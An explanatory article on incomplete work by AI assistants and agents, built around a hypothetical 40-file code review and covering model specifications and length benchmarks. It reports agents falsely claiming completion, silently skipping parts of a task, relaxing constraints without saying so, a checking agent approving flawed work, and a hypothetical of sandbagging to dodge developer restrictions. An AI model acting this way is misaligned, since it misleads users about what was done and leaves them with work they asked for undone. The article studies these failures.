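# Laziness, incomplete work and effort in AI assistants

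## How an assistant's work can fall short

An AI assistant is a language model trained to carry out users' requests, either in a chat or as an agent that uses tools such as file readers and terminals. Assistants sometimes deliver less than the user asked for. An answer may break off, a program may contain a comment where the code should be, a report may cover only half of the material, or the assistant may claim to have done work that it never did. Users often call these faults "laziness", a complaint that became common in late 2023, when many of them found that OpenAI's GPT-4 no longer wrote code out in full. The faults have different causes. For example, raising an output limit fixes an answer that broke off in mid-sentence, but it doesn't fix a report on files that the assistant never opened.

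### How a model writes and why it stops

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The vocabulary includes a stop token, which gets a probability at each step like any other token. The answer ends when the software picks the stop token, with no separate check on whether the answer is long enough.

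An answer can also end because it hits a limit. Developers who build on a model set a maximum number of tokens for each response, and generation stops there even if the sentence is unfinished. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the technical documentation for its Claude models, lists the labels the software uses to record why each response stopped. They include a natural end, the output limit, a full context window, a tool call and a refusal. The label for a natural end shows only that the model ended its turn by itself, so an answer full of gaps can carry the same label as a complete one.

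The context window is all the text that a model can draw on while it writes, including the answer in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The larger Claude models have a window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, in which the model works on the problem before it gives a visible answer. OpenAI does not show these tokens to developers, but it charges for them and counts them towards both the context window and the output limit. A hard problem can take tens of thousands of them. If the output limit is low, the model may use all of it on reasoning, and the developer pays for a response with no visible text. OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out set aside at least 25,000 tokens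 for reasoning and output.

### How an agent works

An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message.

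Bolin's example of such a message, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", ends the turn and is also the account the user gets of what happened. The basic loop has no step that compares the message with what the tools did.

The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the instructions, tools and memory. It also decides when a run ends, so its designers can add checks, such as a second agent that inspects the work before the first one may exit. The harness also has to manage the context window, which fills up as tool results accumulate. In an engineering post on harness design, Anthropic describes two ways to do this. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A context reset starts a new agent with an empty window and a written handover. In both cases the agent loses whatever the summary or handover leaves out,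 and may have to reopen a file to recover it.

### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Further training turns it into an assistant.

To train an assistant from human feedback, developers first have people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, they fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of people would choose it. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well, usually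 with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

That last step uses reinforcement learning, which developers also use without human comparisons. The model attempts a task many times, and a person, a program such as a set of software tests, or another model scores each attempt. In its common forms, the training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. These tokens include the stop token, so training changes when an answer ends as well as what it contains.

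A grader can only score what it can observe. If tests cover nine of ten requirements, an attempt that meets those nine but ignores the tenth gets full marks, and training reinforces the omission along with the rest of the attempt.

### The failures, in a review of 40 files

Suppose a user asks an agent to review a folder of 40 source files from a billing system and list every defect. The files average 3,000 tokens, so they total 120,000, about an eighth of a million-token window. The agent has permission to open every file and has no deadline. The work is complete if the agent reads all 40 files properly and lists the defects it finds, even if it misses a subtle one. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used requests much like this one in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They also made sure the files fitted into each model's window, so lack of space could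 not explain an unread file.

Truncation is the simplest failure. The agent reads everything and begins a long report, which hits the output limit halfway through a sentence about file 31. The user can usually see the break. The software also flags it, and Anthropic advises developers to add a notice for the reader when this happens. If an application ignores the flag and the limit falls between two entries, the user gets a list that seems to end naturally at file 30.

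A placeholder is text that stands in for work. In code, it is typically a comment such as "add logic here" inside a function that otherwise looks finished. An agent reviewing 40 files might give each one a heading in its report but write only "similar issues to those above" under the last fifteen. Someone skimming the report could then think it covers all 40 files.

Skipped parts leave no such trace. The agent reviews 33 files, passes over seven long database scripts in a subfolder, and doesn't mention them in its report. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents that work in a terminal, describes a similar failure in coding, where the agent passes all the tests it wrote itself and submits work that "silently skips one or more clauses from the instruction". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, writes in Redwood Research's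 *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that the agents he works with daily are most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, where nobody can tell at a glance whether the work is complete.

With early stopping, the agent reads the files in order and ends the run after file 18, having read about 54,000 tokens. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls this "premature termination" and defines a formal test for it, which compares the agent's last output with the conditions for ending the task and records a violation if the output does not meet them. (It also defines the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps working after producing its final answer.) Other papers use the term differently. In *Skill Graphs* it refers to an agent that finishes writing its code and exits without testing it, and *CLI-Universe* (2026) classes it as a failure of verification. It is clearer to keep "early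 stopping" for assigned work that the agent leaves undone, and to treat poor testing as a separate problem.

Shallow checking can occur even when the agent opens every file. It might read only the first fifty lines of each, or suspect a rounding error in the invoice code but not run the one calculation that would settle the question. *CLI-Universe* distinguishes agents that skip the check, or do the wrong one, from agents that run a weak one. *Skill Graphs* gives an example of a weak check, in which a few hand-picked assertions cover ordinary inputs and leave out unusual cases. Anthropic describes a version of this in an agent whose only job was to test another agent's work. In early runs, it found real problems, reasoned that they were not serious, and approved the work.

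An agent can also substitute an easier task for the one the user set. An agent asked to find defects in a folder of code needs to follow what the code does, but it might instead run a style checker and return its 200 warnings, or write a summary of each file. This can be hard to notice because the substitute may be good work in itself. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes agents that, on hard tasks with fuzzy or complex constraints, very often relax the constraints and do not always mention it.

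An assistant makes a false claim of completion when it reports on its work, so the claim can accompany any of the other failures. Suppose an agent asked to review 40 files has opened 26 and found twelve defects. If it writes that it covered 26 files and names the other 14, it has disclosed partial completion. If it lists the defects without saying how many files it read, the work is silently incomplete, because the user will assume it read all 40. If it writes "I reviewed all 40 files", it has overclaimed. Smyth and colleagues call these responses admission, omission and explicit overclaim, and they count the last two as misleading.

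Smyth and colleagues say an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its review. An agent that says "I reviewed all 40 files" after opening only 26 has overclaimed, even if the other 14 contain no defects. The standard for having opened a file is deliberately lenient. A file counts as "touched" once a single line unique to it has entered the agent's context, so the agent that read fifty lines of each file would meet this standard.

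Hallucination and false success are easy to confuse with overclaiming. Hallucination usually means a false statement about the world or about the material the model received, whereas an overclaim is a false statement about the agent's own actions, which are already recorded in its context. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. Suppose the user also wants the defects repaired. The agent edits the invoice code, runs a weak test that passes, and reports the bug as fixed, but the invoices still come out wrong. The report is a false success but not an overclaim, because nothing in the agent's record contradicts it.

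### What does not belong on the list

Refusal is different because the user knows the work wasn't done. If the agent declines to review the folder because it contains code for breaking into other people's computers, the user can object or go elsewhere.

Inability is harder to separate from the failures above. An agent that reads all 40 files carefully and still misses a flaw in an encryption routine may lack the skill, and telling it to be thorough would not help. A corrupted file that no tool can open is also outside its control. A follow-up question can serve as a rough test. Greenblatt reports in the Redwood Research post that an agent with unfinished work, when asked whether it completed the full instructions, typically answers at once that it did not, so lack of information is a poor explanation for its earlier silence. For many other cases in the post, though, Greenblatt is unsure how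 much comes from limited ability and how much from bad habits learned in training.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, usually while hiding it. An agent would be sandbagging if it recognised a serious security flaw in file 12 and left it off the list, for example to avoid the restrictions its developer places on models that are too good at finding such flaws. An agent that never opened file 12 might give the user the same list. Telling the two apart requires evidence of intent, such as reasoning text that mentions the flaw and a motive for concealing it. Researchers who study strategic deception commonly give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. Smyth and colleagues did neither, and an agent can overclaim without any such motive. Greenblatt doubts that the behaviour in the Redwood Research post is intentional sabotage.

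Finally, a short answer may be what the user wants. OpenAI advises developers on how to limit the length of responses, saying that shorter ones cost less, arrive sooner and are less likely to go off topic. If the user asks for only the three worst defects, an agent that reads all 40 files and answers in three lines has completed the task, unlike one that writes a twenty-page report on 26 of them.

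## What behaviour specifications count as complete work

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications of how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The wording on thoroughness, length and honesty is therefore the closest thing to an official standard for complete work. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models comply with these specifications, describes OpenAI's as detailed guidelines with examples of good and bad responses, and Anthropic's as a "constitution" of principles. Anthropic rewrote the constitution in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the new text as an attempt to teach the model how to think rather than have it follow a simple list.

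### OpenAI's default on length

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first draft, lists ten default behaviours, including "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". A default is what the model does unless a developer or user asks for something else. The February 2025 version explains this default by listing reasons for longer answers and reasons for shorter ones. Both lists stayed the same in the April update and the October version (OpenAI, 2025).

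OpenAI wants responses to be detailed enough to inform the user, and wants the assistant to "take on laborious tasks without complaint or hesitation". It also prefers something the user can use immediately, such as runnable code or a finished email, to a partial version that needs more work. This preference counts against placeholders in code.

The reasons for shorter answers are that a long response may hit the output limit and break off, and that uninformative or repetitive text wastes the user's time and the developer's money. Neither reason justifies leaving out work the user asked for. OpenAI adds that the assistant should generally do as asked without questioning it, even if that takes a long response.

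In OpenAI's example of a tedious task, a user asks for every week between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024, in a set format. The compliant answer lists them all. The non-compliant one offers to give the number of weeks and suggests a date calculator. (The compliant answer contains a slip of its own, an eight-day "week" from 28 April to 5 May, which survived from the February version to the October one. Even a full list needs checking.)

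OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, from strongest to weakest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The length default is a guideline, so a developer or user can override it without saying so outright. Someone who writes "quick question" has probably done so. An explicit request also overrides the default, so an agent asked to review 40 files can't cite efficiency as a reason for reading only 26.

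The same ranking can make partial work the correct output. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) includes a test case in which a developer has limited a bot to one haiku per response and a user asks for three. Only a single haiku complies, so the bot cannot add a note outside the poem explaining why it wrote fewer than the user wanted.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that the default in the first draft "does not tell us how to make difficult choices". Mowshowitz proposed a rule called "Do Not Be Lazy", under which a model may not refuse or shirk a task because it is long or dull, and must split its response into parts if necessary. Neither developers nor users can override a rule in this scheme. The rule would make little difference to the 40-file review, where the user's request already outranks the default. It would help users of a product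 whose developer has asked for terse answers, but it would also interfere with products like the haiku bot.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a September 2025 revision that added principles for agents and an 18 August 2026 revision that added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". They mention no later change to the length default.

### Saying what is missing

Anthropic's constitution treats watered-down help as a matter of honesty. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that if Claude decides to help with all or part of a task, it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which it defines as intentionally giving a lower-quality response while implying that this is the best Claude can do. Claude may decline all or part of a task without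 giving its reasons, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Mowshowitz thinks openness about holding back is a good rule for people too.

The definition of sandbagging requires intent. An agent that reads 26 of 40 files because of a bad habit from training, and says nothing about the rest, would not be sandbagging. It would still fail to do what Anthropic asks, which is to make any shortfall clear, intentional or not.

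OpenAI's general rule against misleading people has much the same result. The rule covers false statements and "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The assistant should be forthright about its own actions, especially any that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, which would surely include leaving fourteen files unread.

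This rule has user-level authority, so only an explicit instruction can override it. A user who asks for "just a quick look" at the folder implicitly relaxes the length default but doesn't permit the agent to hide what it skipped. OpenAI also says that when an instruction is beyond the assistant's abilities, the assistant should say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. If one of the 40 files is corrupted, the agent should review the other 39 and name the one it couldn't open.

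OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether an assistant must always decline openly. In ordinary refusals, OpenAI wants the assistant to explain briefly why it can't give a full answer and then help with whatever it safely can. But if a straight answer would reveal confidential instructions or dangerous information, the assistant should answer as if it did not know. In one example, a user tries to get the assistant to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, and the assistant replies that it isn't aware of any such application. OpenAI labels this reply a lie of omission but marks it as compliant. Under the passage from Anthropic, Claude could withhold its reasons but would have to make clear that it was declining. OpenAI considers prompts like the one in its example extremely unlikely in normal use, so the difference matters little for a code review.

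### Four standards for the 40 files

These texts imply at least four standards for judging whether work is adequate, and they don't always agree.

The most literal standard requires the assistant to deliver every item the user asked for. The list of weeks is one example, and a request to rename every variable in a long file is another. OpenAI counts showing the general pattern and abbreviating the rest as a violation. In the billing review, the agent would have to open all 40 files and list every defect it finds, however small.

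Another standard is whether the work serves the user's purpose. OpenAI requires the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and the preference for immediately usable work supports this standard too. Suppose the user wants the review because invoices go out on Friday. A list of 200 defects in file order would be literally complete, but it would not help much if the defect that doubles customers' bills were number 143.

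A user might instead expect what a conscientious professional would deliver. OpenAI compares the assistant to a "conscientious employee", but mainly to explain when it should push back or raise a concern, so applying the comparison to thoroughness goes slightly beyond its main purpose. A good human reviewer would run the calculation needed to confirm or rule out a suspected rounding error, and would list the billing bug first. They would also do only what was asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks only for type annotations to be added to code, and OpenAI counts it as a violation when the assistant also fixes a likely bug. By the same reasoning, an agent asked to list defects should not start repairing them.

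The last standard is the best result within a stated budget. OpenAI requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", which includes how much time and money the agent may spend. It suggests recording a maximum cost and a latest finishing time. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. At 3,000 tokens a file, a reading budget of 60,000 tokens covers 20 of the 40 files, so the agent should read the 20 that matter most.

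A few possible reviews show the disagreements most clearly. Suppose a code generator produced ten of the files as near-identical copies, and the budget standard allows 60,000 tokens of reading.

| What the agent does | Every item requested | User's purpose | Conscientious professional | Best within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 40 files, tests nothing, lists every defect it notices | Met | Met only if the serious defects are visible without testing | Not met | Not met: 120,000 tokens |
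| Reads the 30 hand-written files and one copy, tests its suspicions, names the nine files it skipped | Not met | Met, if the copies differ only trivially | Met | Not met: 93,000 tokens |
| Reads the 20 riskiest files, tests its suspicions, names the 20 it skipped | Not met | Partly met | Met only if the user agreed to the budget | Met |

OpenAI gives some guidance on choosing between the standards. An agreed budget comes first, because the agent must keep to the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval to do more. The agent that reads 20 files is therefore right to stop if the user set that budget, but not otherwise.

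The agent that skips nine copies is a harder case because it departs from the wording of the request to serve what it takes to be the intent. OpenAI allows the assistant to act on a reasonable assumption if it states the assumption. But reading the other nine files would use only 27,000 tokens, and the agent has no budget to stay within, so it would be simpler to read them.

The passage from Anthropic's constitution distinguishes the same reviews by what the agent discloses. The agents that name the files they skipped have been open about that shortfall, although Claude would still need to help as well as it could with the part it took on. The agent that reads everything without running tests would have to say so.

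### Checking, cost and work that does not fit

Where errors seem likely, OpenAI wants the assistant to use techniques such as sanity-checking its final answer or comparing several ways of solving the problem. This gives an agent a reason to test a suspected rounding error, but doesn't determine whether it should test one invoice or a thousand. OpenAI also asks for more caution when the stakes are high, but doesn't specify how much.

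It also sometimes accepts a warning in place of a reliable check. In one example, a user wants a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. A draft is compliant with a note that the user may want to double-check the count, but a violation without it. This seems reasonable for a poem, but asking the user to double-check every entry in a code review would hand much of the work back to them.

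OpenAI is stricter about giving up. It finds only "minor issues" with an assistant that describes its failed attempts at a difficult competition maths problem and offers to keep trying, but it counts the reply "This question is too hard for me" as a violation. Mowshowitz, discussing the same example in the first draft, thought the second reply was fine, since even most people who enter that competition can't solve most of its problems. Both replies may be honest, but OpenAI seems to grade them on effort and give credit for an attempt the user can see.

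OpenAI mentions that thoroughness burdens both users, who have to wait and read, and developers, who generally pay by the token. When the right balance between cost, speed and quality is unclear, the assistant should find out what the user prefers if that is practical, and otherwise make reasonable assumptions. This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much extra cost a gain in quality justifies. For example, a user who asks for "every defect" hasn't said whether finding one more is worth doubling the bill.

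A long answer costs OpenAI more to produce than a short one, but a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for both. The Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal, and a model that cut answers short to save the company money would arguably break that rule. The rule applies to the assistant's choices within a conversation, but OpenAI sets the default amount of reasoning, which it says it adjusts periodically to balance quality against speed.

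The guidance is most specific about tasks that don't fit into one response. In OpenAI's example, a user wants changes throughout a Python file that is longer than the output limit of 1,024 tokens. The assistant should explain that it can't output the whole file at once, deliver the first part and offer to continue. It violates the guidance if it runs out of tokens mid-message, refuses the task, or abbreviates parts of the file for the user to fill in.

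This works in a chat, where the user can reply "continue", but less well when another program reads the output. In that case OpenAI wants exactly the format the developer requested, with no surrounding text. If the format is a bare list of defects, the agent has nowhere to mention that it reviewed only ten files. The simplest remedy is for the developer to add a field for unreviewed files.

### How well models comply

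OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Guo and Wolfe measured the gap using 596 short test conversations covering 225 "focus areas", each based on a clause in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using a short rubric. Guo and Wolfe took the median grade and counted a 6 or 7 as compliant.

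| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. They also expect some improvement simply because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own answers. Researchers checked the rubrics against human labels, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

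The results give little information about complete work in particular. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by almost 30 percentage points on the part of the document called "Do the best work", but in the October 2025 version that part covers avoiding errors, not overstepping, being creative and suiting the output to people or programs. The default on thoroughness and length appears under style. The test also has fewer than three prompts per focus area on average, so it measures only roughly how models handle any single clause.

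The published test also did not include agents. Guo and Wolfe say that OpenAI measures agentic behaviour internally with other evaluations and that they plan to extend the public set. For now, a model could score well on all 596 prompts and still leave 14 of the 40 files unread.

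## Why long answers come out short or partial

A user who asks for a 10,000-word report may get 2,000 words, and a user who asks for 20 recommendations may get 17. Both can happen in a single response, without a long agent run. The answer may hit an output limit, the model may produce its stop token too soon, its training examples may have been mostly short, or it may leave individual items out of a long list.

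### Output limits

For most current models, a hard token limit is rarely the reason an answer comes out short or partial. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper on coding performance, counts how often each model's output stopped at the limit. This was rare except in the Qwen3.8 family, and many of the responses that reached the limit already contained a complete solution.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), running out of tokens was the main cause of failure on questions about long lists. A higher token limit helped GPT-5.4 but didn't always help Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 64,000 on five questions where Opus had run out. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

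### The learned chance of stopping

Even a small chance of picking the stop token adds up over a long answer. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of stopping at each break between sections. A 40-section report has 39 breaks, so the model would finish it only about 14% of the time (0.95³⁹).

Models learn when to stop from the texts they train on, and what they learn may not carry over to longer texts. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared small neural networks trained to predict an end token with otherwise identical networks that were not. The researchers made every network continue to the correct length, so none could fail by stopping early. The networks trained to predict the end still did worse on sequences longer than those in training, apparently because their internal states tracked length in a way that broke down beyond those lengths.

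*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from long writing tasks that were each run five times. On one task, which asked for 100 sections and about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176. Some answers stopped early with a closing phrase such as "I hope these sections are helpful", and others skipped from an early section to the last.

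He and colleagues then changed how the software chose tokens. They blocked the stop token and common closing phrases until the last section, and made the title of the next section more likely once the current one was long enough. Output from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from 445 words to 15,651, and a model that scored the content rated it no lower. This shows that Qwen could write far more than it normally did, but because the method changes several things at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of the stop token.

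He and colleagues also looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the preceding text. Attention to the user's requirements normally spiked at the start of each section, and this pattern broke down before the model stopped or skipped ahead. They treat the breakdown as a correlate of these failures and don't claim that it causes them.

### Short examples in fine-tuning

In 2024, the best explanation for short answers was the example responses that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 48 prompts asking for 1,000 to 30,000 words. The longest responses from every model were about 2,000 words, and the researchers checked that output limits were not the cause.

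To test whether fine-tuning examples limit output length, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a dataset of 180,000 examples, which excluded responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The resulting models could write at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The base model had seen much longer texts in earlier training, so the limit seems to come from the fine-tuning examples.

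The 1,000-word version kept 98% of the data and the 2,000-word version kept 99.9%, so restoring fewer than 2% of the examples doubled the maximum length. Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 long examples, mostly between 2,000 and 10,000 words, and the models they trained wrote more than 10,000 words in one response. The controlled test covered only one small model, but its result is consistent with what has happened since, as leading models no longer have the 2,000-word ceiling.

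### Items lost from long lists

An answer can be long enough and still miss things the user asked for. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as including one word, avoiding another or ending with a set sentence. A program checked every rule. The figures below are the percentages of essays that followed all their rules, based on 160 essays for each model at each number of rules.

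| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Some of these failures are slips, such as using a forbidden word, rather than omissions. But most failures are omissions in IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. According to the review in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), even the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. With 150 to 200 words to include, models missed words near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the start.

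Models are also worse at producing a complete list than at judging whether a given item belongs on it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of a list as the product of the probabilities of each item, given the items before it, and the probability of stopping after the last one. The model has to decide when to stop without checking the candidates it left out. One test gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and scored their answers from 0 to 1, with missing and wrongly included words both lowering the score. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their score for judging words one at a time rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while their score for listing the matching words rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

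These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, the gap between judging and listing almost vanished. But this test had an explicit rule that was easy to apply to each word, unlike a request for "all the relevant risks" in a contract. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that in such cases a model would leave things out even with unlimited space, because it has no principled method for determining when the list is complete.

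### A worked example with 20 items

Suppose a user asks for 20 items and the model completes each one independently with probability 0.97. The chance that the whole answer is complete is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. About 34% of answers would lack exactly one item, and the remaining 12% would lack two or more. For 95% of answers to be complete, the model would need to complete each item with probability of about 99.74%, missing only about one in 390.

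Treating omissions as independent is a simplification, because they often occur together. If a model stops halfway through 6% of its answers and completes the rest, items appear 97% of the time on average, and 94% of answers are complete.

Items also differ in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate on single instructions ranged from 62%, for hitting a specific character count, to 100%, for adding a title. If a request has 20 items, and 19 are certain to appear while the other has a 40% chance, answers will include 97% of the items on average, but only 40% of answers will be complete.

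The chance of completing each item can also fall as the list grows. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when it received 19 together. In Eliav's results, Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays when given ten rules, but in only 24% when given 40. If its success rate per rule had stayed the same, it would have followed all 40 in about 77% of essays.

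### A small study of "laziness"

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) define laziness as "premature truncation of responses or partial compliance with multi-part requests". They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model three requests: a five-topic explanation of quantum mechanics, a list of at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a 1,000-word essay. Each model answered once by default and once with an added instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible. A program scored the default answers from 0 to 1 on how many expected concepts they covered.

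| Model and request | Default words | Words when urged | Coverage | Shortfall in the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | 0.70 | 2 of 5 topics missing |
| GPT-4o, list of challenges | 299 | 269 | 0.90 | 3 of 8 items missing |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | 0.40 | Two-thirds of the length missing |
| DeepSeek, quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | 0.30 | Some topics missing |
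| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 0.20 | 87% of the length missing |

Ma and Liu conclude that laziness is "pervasive", but five default answers are too few to support that. They report no repeated runs and no figures for DeepSeek's list. Even if the five requests were a random sample, a true failure rate of 55% would produce five failures out of five about one time in twenty. The coverage score is also crude, since a list missing three of its eight items scored 0.90.

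The study shows that a model can give a short answer even when it is capable of a longer one. GPT-4o wrote 326 words by default and 988 when urged. But the urged answers also used a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, so the instruction alone may not account for the difference. Ma and Liu suggest that training from human feedback taught the models to be brief, but they didn't test this.

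Ma and Liu also discuss an earlier finding that GPT-4o followed all ten instructions it was given only about 15% of the time. If it followed each instruction 90% of the time and failures were independent, it would follow all ten 35% of the time. Ma and Liu take the gap as a sign that errors compound. However, the 90% is only their illustration, and a success rate of 83% per instruction would give about 15% without any compounding.

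### Length benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 10,800 prompts. It gave each of 360 English and Chinese tasks ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or Chinese characters), and set each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum. When the prompt asked for an exact length, a perfect match scored 100, an answer 50% too long scored 37 and one 50% too short scored 8. Short answers lost more points because users can trim a long answer more easily than they can extend a short one.

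When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models had average scores below 60. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 75.4, but no model consistently scored above 40 when asked for 4,096 words or more. When the requested length was 8,192 words, Zhang and colleagues found "lazy strategies", such as stopping early or refusing to write the text, in more than 10% of responses on average. Most models also estimated their own word counts poorly. On long tasks, they wrote too little and reported more words than they had produced.

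Newer models come much closer to the requested length. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5,584, Grok 4 2,765 and GPT-4o 1,241. Some recent models write too much. *MA-Bench* (2026) capped planning briefs at 3,000 words. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the cap in 27 of 30 briefs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, while GPT-6 Astra stayed within it every time.

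Models still vary in how reliably they can write 10,000 words. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked for a story of that length in one response. GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target on 74% of first attempts, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on only 21%. Much longer texts remain difficult even in instalments. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) asked models for texts of 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, eleven times as many as GPT-4o mini's but still less than half the target, assuming roughly four characters per token.

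Omitted content may now be a bigger problem than short answers. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) tested reviews that were supposed to cover everything in a recording or paper. Reviews written in a single call covered only about two-thirds of the facts that a separate model had extracted for checking. When the reviewing model transcribed the same sources, its transcripts contained almost all of the omitted content, so the model had taken that content in but left it out when writing the review.

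Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, found a similar loss when matching classical texts to their English translations. On ten long texts, a single model call recovered 71% of the matches that human editors had made. With the same texts cut into chunks, single calls recovered 93%. Metzger used the editors' own matches to decide where to cut, so an ordinary user might not gain as much. Chunking also shortens both what the model reads and what it writes, so the result doesn't show whether long input or long output caused the omissions.

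## The GPT-4 complaints of 2023 and placeholder code

In late November 2023, many ChatGPT users reported that GPT-4 had started leaving work for them to do. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints within two weeks and released a model in January 2024 that it hoped would help, but its statements at the time did not identify a cause. Although the models involved are now several generations old, the episode is still a good example of how hard it is to diagnose this kind of fault from outside, because users proposed many explanations but could test only a few.

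### What users saw and what OpenAI said

GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, came out in preview in early November. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'* collected complaints from the end of that month. Rohit Krishnan asked for a table and got only the first three lines. Matt Wensing asked for a list of dates up to 5 May 2024, and ChatGPT would not start without being told how many weeks that covered. The list-of-weeks example in OpenAI's Model Spec closely resembles this request. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the game Pong and got code with placeholders and to-do comments, which kept appearing after Dobos told ChatGPT to leave them out.

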